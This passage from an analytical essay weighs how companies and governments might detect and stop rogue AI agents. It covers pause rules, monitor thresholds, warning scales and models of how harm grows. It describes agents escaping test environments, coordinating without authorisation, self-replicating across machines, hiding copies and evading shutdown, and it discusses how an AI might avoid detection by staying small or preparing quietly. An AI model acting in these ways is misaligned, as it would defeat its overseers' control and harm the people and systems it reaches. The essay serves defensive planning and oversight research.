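If failing to stop a rogue AI would do 99 times as much harm as a mistaken pause, responders should pause whenever they think there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is real. Few people would stop a colleague's experiment on a 1% suspicion without a rule requiring it, because the colleague will certainly be annoyed and the harm will probably not happen.

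The rule might have changed the outcome on 27 June, because the responders could hardly have proved that the alert was false. But the alert might not have ranked as severe. The responders could also have called it false because probing was part of the test, since "false" can mean either that the activity did not happen or that it happened and was allowed.

OpenAI is trying to reduce that ambiguity with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Each behaviour has a set response. The planned procedure covers what employees notice as well as what monitors flag. If such a list had existed in May, the team that saw agents using the message board would have had to report it without first judging how important it was.

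### Blocking first, and targets with no default

Anthropic has gone further in its hacking tests by having a monitor stop them without waiting for a person. The monitor, built after Anthropic's July findings, alerts a person, who decides whether to let the test continue. Business Today reports that it is a real-time classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access, and that Anthropic resumed external testing after a pause of about a month.

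OpenAI's monitor for customers is automatic too, but it runs while the agent works instead of holding up each action. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Checking each action before allowing it avoids that problem but delays every action.

Security companies set time limits for incident response long before AI agents were a concern. CrowdStrike's "1-10-60" target gives defenders one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to contain it.

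| Rule | Time for people to decide | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, severe internal alerts | 30 minutes after the page | The activity continues for now; automatic termination is planned |
| Anthropic, hacking tests | None needed | The classifier can already have blocked the action |
| OpenAI, customers' use of Astra | None needed | The monitor can pause or end the conversation |
| CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 | Part of the 60 minutes for containment | The intruder stays |

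A team that misses CrowdStrike's target has performed badly, but the target doesn't require any action. OpenAI's rule requires a pause if the investigation isn't finished by the deadline, instead of allowing a longer wait.

Few organisations seem likely to meet 1-10-60 in full. In Mandiant's latest figures, victims who found intrusions themselves took a median of nine days to do so, against a target of one minute. AISI met the sixty-minute limit but missed the one-minute limit by days. The sixty-minute limit has also become generous, at about twice the average breakout time for criminals in 2025.

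### The price of a sensitive monitor

A default to stop is only affordable if most alerts deserve it. Take the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, six of which were real incidents. Suppose a monitor catches all six and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then raises

141,000 × 0.001 = 141 false alarms

and only 6 of its 147 alerts, or 4%, are real. The table shows what happens with stricter and looser settings, if each false alarm takes half an hour to check.

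| Runs wrongly flagged | False alarms | Hours of checking | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 14 | 7 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 70.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 1,410 | 705 | 0.4% |

If a missed incident is 99 times as bad as a mistaken pause, as assumed earlier, pausing for an unexamined alert makes sense in the first two rows but not in the third. Whether the rule is sensible can therefore depend on the monitor.

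The reason to accept more false alarms is speed. A monitor with a low threshold reacts to weaker evidence, so it can flag a bad run earlier. Suppose it does so after one hour instead of five, at the cost of flagging 1% of innocent runs instead of 0.1%. If the runs are spread over 30 days, that means 47 false alarms a day. One person on call around the clock could check 48 a day and would be busy 98% of the time. Because alerts arrive at random, some would come in clusters and a queue would form. If they kept arriving at that rate, the standard formula for such a queue puts the average wait at

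0.98 / (2 × 0.02) × 30 minutes = 735 minutes, or about 12 hours

At the 1% setting, the monitor would save four hours, but the queue would add twelve. At the 0.1% setting, with about five alarms a day, the average wait is under two minutes. A second person would bring the wait at the 1% setting down to minutes as well, but the two of them would have to dismiss 235 false alarms for every real one. Strictly, the wait is part of detection, because no one has seen the alert yet, but the bottleneck is still the people who have to decide.

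Under OpenAI's rule, responders must pause any run they have not cleared within 30 minutes. A backlog therefore no longer delays the cutoff, but it causes many harmless runs to be paused before anyone has reviewed them. This is a good reason to reserve the rule for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI does.

Automated investigators can also reduce the number of alerts that people must review. If a first monitor flags 1% of innocent runs and a second clears 99 out of 100 of those, only about 14 false alarms reach a person. But a real incident must then be flagged by both monitors. If each passes on 90% of the real incidents it sees, and their mistakes are unrelated, people hear about only 81%. The checking also takes computing power, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches.

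### Warning levels

The thirty-minute rule covers one run at a time. Companies and governments might also want to agree beforehand on what to do as evidence builds up over months. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed a scale for this that counts evidence of seven behaviours, including deception, resistance to being shut down and taking resources without permission.

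| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours observed anywhere |
| 1 | Observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more behaviours in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
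| 5 | Control has failed and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale is meant to help engineers and executives agree on their responses before a threshold is crossed. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not assign an action to each level, so the scale speeds up a decision only if somebody adds those actions. A developer could, for example, commit to suspending all tests with internet access at Level 3.

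The levels also leave room for argument. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. Yet it found three of the behaviours in the worst AISI run: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two in one system is one of the criteria for Level 3, and three in one case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The lower rating is defensible, because the incidents were few and happened during tests. But the scale's own publisher had to weigh the criteria against one another, and a company with a costly commitment tied to Level 3 would have a strong reason to do the same. A narrower trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outsider's system, would be harder to dispute.

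A response based on the scale may also come too late in the worst cases. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the highest levels there may not be enough time after detection to intervene and contain them.

### Objections

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the company's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. If this happens often, users will look for a product that doesn't interrupt them. The usual argument for stopping first is that a pause, unlike an intrusion, can be undone. This holds where people can review the agent's actions and resume, as they sometimes can in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It holds less well for software that uses the model through OpenAI's API, where the task simply stops.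 The argument is therefore strongest for internal tests, where a mistaken stop mostly just delays the developer.

Staff may also learn to ignore alerts that are nearly always false. Automatic termination would partly solve this, because an ignored alert would end the test. But it would also give tired responders a reason to click "false alarm" as fast as possible. OpenAI's requirement of a conclusive finding guards against this only if somebody later checks a sample of the dismissed alerts.

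A harder objection to answer is that a private company sets the terms. OpenAI decides which alerts are severe, what counts as conclusive and when a run may restart, and it loses time and money whenever it stops one. It can also change the rule. When two members of Congress asked about the July incident, the company told them it was building automated shutdown but did not hand over the logs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market. But the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was never on the market, and no regulator could have acted within half an hour.

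Someone inside the company has to make the immediate decision, but outsiders could help write the rule and check whether staff follow it. A law could require companies to stop the AI by default, set a minimum list of severe alerts and give inspectors the record of every alert and its outcome. The board of OpenAI's foundation has a safety committee that oversees these measures, but the committee is part of the organisation it oversees.

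### Only on the operator's own machines

Even a rule that is followed consistently binds only the company that adopts it, and only on systems that company controls. Pausing a run on OpenAI's servers does not stop copies or programs on other people's machines, or invalidate stolen passwords. OpenAI's monitoring also covers its own customers' traffic unevenly. OpenAI notes that it cannot automatically pause some requests because the system has no way to link them into one conversation.

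Hugging Face could have adopted a similar rule for cutting off intruders, but only a rule at OpenAI could have stopped the agents at their source.

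## Whether faster coordination helps when detection is slow

Governments and companies can rehearse a joint response, agree on who calls whom and draft shutdown orders in advance, but these preparations help only once somebody has noticed the rogue AI. One argument is that if the AI has already been active for weeks by then, an extra day or two spent deciding hardly matters, so the effort should go into monitoring instead. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave this view some support when he told Scientific American that the common failure in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta was a lack of monitoring.

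The argument fails where people notice early and then struggle to act together, as with Conficker. Where detection is slow, whether it holds depends on how the harm grows. The three models below differ in how harm grows, and all their numbers are illustrative. They start from a lag of 20 days: 14 for detection (Mandiant's latest median for human intruders), 3 for attribution, 2 for the decision and 1 for execution.

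### If harm grows steadily

Suppose the AI does the same amount of harm, h, every day until the cutoff. The total is then

H = h × (D + A + C + E) = 20h

Better coordination halves the decision and execution stages, from three days to one and a half. This cuts the total lag from 20 days to 18.5 and, if harm is proportional to the lag, reduces the harm by 7.5%. Halving detection time would save seven days and 35% of the harm. Even an instant decision and cutoff would save only 15%, so on this assumption the argument that faster coordination helps little when detection is slow holds up well.

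Even when detection is slow, speeding up another stage may be a better use of effort than improving monitoring. A stage's share of the delay limits how much time can be saved there, but each day saved prevents the same 5% of the harm at any stage. Planning is the better choice if a week of it can take a day off the decision, while taking a day off detection requires a new monitoring system.

### If harm doubles every two days

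Now suppose the harm done so far doubles every two days, as it might if an AI kept copying itself:

H(T) = H₀ × 2^(T/2)

Over 20 days the harm grows 1,024-fold. Saving s days multiplies the final harm by 2^(−s/2), so the same day and a half now removes

1 − 2^(−1.5/2) ≈ 0.405, or about 40%

| Change | Days saved | Harm avoided, steady growth | Harm avoided, doubling every two days |
|---|---|---|---|
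| Halve decision and execution | 1.5 | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Halve attribution | 1.5 | 7.5% | 40.5% |
| Halve detection | 7 | 35% | 91.2% |

A day saved at any stage brings the cutoff forward by a day and so removes 29% of the final harm. This holds even though most of the harm comes late. Detection takes up 70% of the lag, but only an eighth of the final harm has happened by the time it ends. The last three days, when officials decide and engineers carry out the order, make up 15% of the lag and produce 65% of the harm. Halving detection helps more than halving a later stage only because it saves more days.

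Faster detection and faster coordination partly substitute for each other here. Halving the time spent on decision and execution reduces the harm from 1,024 units to 609 when detection is slow, and from 91 units to 54 when detection time has already been halved. Both reductions are about 40 percent, but the first prevents 415 units of harm and the second only 37.

### If there is a point of no return

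In the last model, a cutoff works only if responders complete it by day 10, because after that the AI has, for instance, put copies where nobody can find them. If detection always took 14 days, faster coordination would be useless, since the deadline would pass before anybody noticed the AI. But detection times vary a great deal. Suppose they follow an exponential distribution, which means that an AI still undetected has the same chance of being noticed each day. If the median is m days, the chance of noticing it within t days is 1 − 2^(−t/m).

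Let N be the day of no return and L the combined length of attribution, decision and execution. Responders succeed if they notice the AI by day N − L, so

P = 1 − 2^(−(N − L)/m)

If responders have ten days in total (N = 10), the later stages take six days (L = 6) and the median detection time is 14 days (m = 14), they have to detect the rogue AI within four days, and the chance of that is 18%. Cutting the later stages to one day gives them nine days to detect it and doubles the chance to 36%. Halving the median detection time to seven days, with the later stages still taking six, gives a 33% chance. Doing both gives a 59% chance.

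Faster coordination therefore helps slightly more than faster detection in this example, even though detection is typically by far the longest stage. The comparison somewhat favors coordination, because it cuts five days out of six, including most of the time for attribution. Halving only the decision and execution stages, as in the earlier models, would raise the chance from 18% to 24%.

The two improvements add 18 and 15 percentage points separately, but 41 together. Faster coordination gives people more days in which noticing the AI is still useful, and faster detection makes them more likely to notice it on those days. The table shows how this effect changes with the median detection time.

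| Median detection time | Chance of success, later stages take 6 days | Chance of success, later stages take 1 day | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 94% | 99.8% | 6 |
| 4 days | 50% | 79% | 29 |
| 7 days | 33% | 59% | 26 |
| 14 days | 18% | 36% | 18 |
| 28 days | 9% | 20% | 11 |
| 122 days | 2% | 5% | 3 |

The last row uses Mandiant's median for espionage. Faster coordination barely helps against an AI that hides as well as those spies, because detection nearly always comes after day 10. It also helps little in the top rows of the table, where responders usually succeed anyway. It doesn't help at all if the stages after detection still take more than ten days, so a group of governments that cuts its response from 30 days to 12 gains nothing against this particular AI.

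Real detection times are more spread out than the exponential formula implies. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, 41.5% of intrusions were detected within a week, compared with 29% under the formula, and almost 12% took more than six months to detect, compared with practically none. If detections were spread evenly within each of Mandiant's time bands, faster coordination would raise the chance of success from 24% to 43%, about the same gain as under the formula.

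Nobody would know the day of no return in advance either. If it also follows an exponential distribution, with a median of n days, the chance of success becomes

P = n/(n + m) × 2^(−L/n)

The formula multiplies the fraction, which is the chance that people notice the AI before the point of no return, by the chance that they then finish responding in time. With n = 10, the combined chance starts at 27%. Either improvement alone raises it to 39%, and both together raise it to 55%. Because the formula multiplies the two chances, faster coordination is nearly worthless when the chance of noticing in time is very low.

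The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* treats early detection and fast response as substitutes. People who see a meteorite coming years ahead can respond slowly, and people who react quickly enough may survive a flash flood they did not foresee. This fits the doubling model, in which a day saved in detection is worth the same as a day saved in response. When there is a deadline, faster response can make up for slower detection only up to a point, because no response is fast enough if people notice the threat after the deadline.

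### How fast a self-copying AI might spread

Published work on AI replication differs widely on which of these assumptions is realistic. The fastest figures come from a Palisade Research paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which reports that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In one run, a model spread from one machine to three others, each in a different country, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The paper contrasts these times with a median detection time of ten days, taken from an earlier edition of Mandiant's report.

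In that run, each copy made only one more, so it does not show doubling. Palisade also built a simulator in which every copy keeps making new ones at the measured speed and success rate. It produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Starting from one copy, that means doubling about every 53 minutes. This result supports the second model, with a doubling time far shorter than two days.

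Palisade's researchers call the result an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and in the tests the machines had weak defences and the models knew which ones to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in practice would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable hardware. At the simulated rate, the copies would also run out of machines long before a detection time of 14 days. There would be 169 million copies (13,000 × 13,000) after one day, and each needs one or two powerful graphics processors.

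An experiment with a limited supply of machines produced steady growth instead. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an AI-driven worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 machines. After seven days, it had copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or about three a day. Growth was linear at first, then slowed as the worm ran short of machines, especially ones it could break into easily. This is the best experimental support for the first model, although it comes from one small network where every machine had a known weakness and nobody was defending them. A worm that could move on to other networks might keep accelerating.

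Harm can also accelerate while the worm spreads at a steady rate. If every captured machine does damage for as long as the worm holds it, total harm grows with the square of the time. Cutting the lag from 20 days to 18.5 then avoids 1 − (18.5/20)², or 14%, of the harm, nearly twice the gain in the first model.

*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack would spread from one AI agent to another while people occasionally clean up the affected agents. The attack spreads exponentially and then settles at a level that depends on how fast people clean up. In the baseline, they reset 5% of affected agents in each cycle of interaction. The spreading rate is then 21 to 32 times the clean-up rate, which leaves 95% to 97% of the agents affected. By the same formula, people would have to reset between 66% and 81% of affected agents per cycle to make the attack die out.

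Once an attack has reached its maximum size, each further day adds about the same amount of harm. The doubling model then becomes the steady one, and deciding a day and a half sooner again prevents little harm. Fast spread is therefore a strong argument for quick coordination only if people detect the attack while it is still growing.

#### Thresholds instead of dates

A point of no return might depend on how many agents there are rather than on how long they have been running. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a group of agents that work together to add more agents. Over one round of attempts, the group of N changes by

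N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents added per existing agent if it does, and μ is the share of agents lost in the meantime, for example because people detect them or shut them down. The group grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ. Since larger groups are assumed to succeed more often, there can be a critical size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows.

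In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs 20% to break even, so it would die out. The critical size is

16 × ((1 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20))^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

where 0.035 describes how much the agents gain from collaborating. If responders removed agents a quarter faster, the break-even rate would rise to 25% and the critical size to about 2,900. Responders could achieve that by noticing agents sooner or by acting sooner once they had noticed them, and the model does not distinguish between the two.

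On this model, responders may be able to recover even after the point of no return, without finding every copy. If a cutoff brought the group below the critical size, the remaining copies would dwindle. Crawley and Tanaka describe the model as a toy theory, and it does not establish that any existing group of agents is near a threshold. They also point out a large gap in testing, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results for groups of at most 16 agents on cybersecurity-related tasks.

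*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 essay, takes the opposite view of leftover copies. In its scenario, an AI rents its own hardware. If a processor costs a dollar an hour and the AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for more copies, and their number grows exponentially before levelling off. The essay argues that an AI able to adapt and hide from its pursuers would be past the point of no return, because it could hibernate on a few computers and would need to survive in only one place to spread again. It differs from Crawley and Tanaka on whether a lone copy can support itself, which would mean there is no critical population size to get below.

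A critic who replied to the essay thinks the threat is overrated for AIs that are not far beyond human ability. Such AIs would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to evade attempts to find them. They would also have to keep up with the leading companies' models on a fraction of the computing power, and fool the police if they spent large sums. The critic worries more about AIs that people deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks. If this is right, rogue copies might remain a lasting nuisance whose harm grows slowly, as in the first model.

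METR has helped define the problem but has not settled how fast copies would spread. Its 2024 threat model of rogue replication describes AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. METR later judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, posed a low risk of rogue replication. That judgement concerned whether such a model could begin replicating at all, and newer models have more of the necessary abilities. In Palisade's tests, the related GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in the 85 runs where it did not refuse, while GPT-5.4, released four months later, produced them in 12 of 36. Both were installing another company's openly available model because they had no access to their own weights.

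EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* models competition between cooperative and uncooperative AIs. Its central estimate gives neither group an advantage, with wide uncertainty in both directions, which is another reason not to assume that rogue AIs would outgrow the rest. If the two groups grow equally fast, the help responders get from cooperative AIs could keep pace with the threat.

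### Quiet preparation, then fast action

All three models measure time from the first unauthorised action, but an AI may spend a long time collecting passwords and access without harming anyone, then do all its damage in an afternoon. In that case, a long dwell time would not mean a long period of harm.

Suppose an AI prepares for 30 days and then attacks. People notice the attack at once, and the damage doubles every two hours until they finish attribution, decision and execution. If those three stages take 12 hours, the damage grows 64-fold. If they take six hours, it grows eightfold, so faster coordination avoids 87.5% of the harm, even though the 12 hours are less than 2% of the 30.5 days between the start of preparation and the end of the response. A stage's share of the total time can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm speeding it up would avoid.

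Detecting the AI earlier would have been better still, provided that responders cut it off before the attack began on day 30. Noticing it on day 10 would probably have prevented the attack. But if responders take two days to act, noticing it on day 29 instead of day 30 only lets them cut it off a day sooner, after the attack has started. The quiet period works like the point of no return in the third model, with N = 30. With the espionage median of 122 days for detection and six days for the later stages, people would have a 13% chance of stopping the AI before it attacked. Cutting those stages to one day would raise the chance to only 15%, so faster coordination would help mostly after the attack had started.

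The preparation may also do irreversible damage while everything still seems normal, for example if the AI uses the 30 days to hide copies. If the attack takes only minutes, no group of people can agree on a response in time, so responders would have to rely on earlier detection or on automatic cutoffs like the one Anthropic uses in its hacking tests.

### Louder activity is easier to notice

The models also treat detection time as independent of what the AI is doing. But an AI that makes many copies gives people more chances to notice it. Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model weights around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Air and colleagues are less confident, because such large transfers are routine where people work with AI, and their agents used several methods.

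Suppose that people have a 1% chance per day of noticing each copy, and that noticing one alerts them to the rest. The chance that someone has noticed reaches 50% after about 69 copy-days, which could be one copy running for 69 days or 69 copies running for one day.

| Growth | Median detection time | Copies at that point | Copies if the later stages take 6 days | Copies if they take 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
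| None | 69 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling every two days | 9.3 days | 25 | 200 | 35 |
| Doubling every day | 5.6 days | 49 | about 3,100 | 98 |

A faster-growing AI gets caught sooner but is bigger when that happens. It still has only a few dozen copies when it is detected, and its growth after that depends on how long attribution, decision and execution take. If it doubles daily, cutting those stages from six days in total to one leaves 98 copies to deal with instead of about 3,100. So slow detection is least likely to make faster coordination pointless for the fastest-growing AIs, where delay does the most harm.

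An AI could avoid attention by staying small, but it would give up most of the benefit of copying itself. It might also prepare quietly and grow quickly only once it was ready.

### Warnings that shorten detection

Coordination can also speed up detection, because an organisation that discovers a problem can warn others to look for it. Anthropic's review, which began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, found intrusions that had gone unnoticed for months. The argument against coordination depends on the assumption that organisations work together only after detection, to approve and carry out a shutdown.

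In the third model, suppose the AI is inside five organisations, each with a median detection time of 14 days and each equally likely to be the one that notices first. If their chances of noticing are independent, the median time until the first of them does so is 14/5, or 2.8 days. Say it takes a day to warn the others, and the later stages still take six. The AI must then be noticed within three days, and the chance of success is

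1 − 2^(−3/2.8) ≈ 52%

compared with 18% for an organisation on its own. If lawyers hold the warning back for four days, the chance drops to zero, because even a discovery on the first day would come too late. Sharing a warning shortens detection only if people do it quickly, which takes the same contacts, trust and advance agreement as a joint shutdown. If the five organisations also cut the later stages to one day, their chance rises to 86%.

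Estimates of detection time are optimistic if they assume that organizations detect intrusions independently. If each of the nearly 18,000 SolarWinds customers exposed to the tampered updates had independently had a median detection time of 14 days, one of them would have noticed within about a minute. Detection took more than eight months because they all trusted the same supplier and had the same blind spot.
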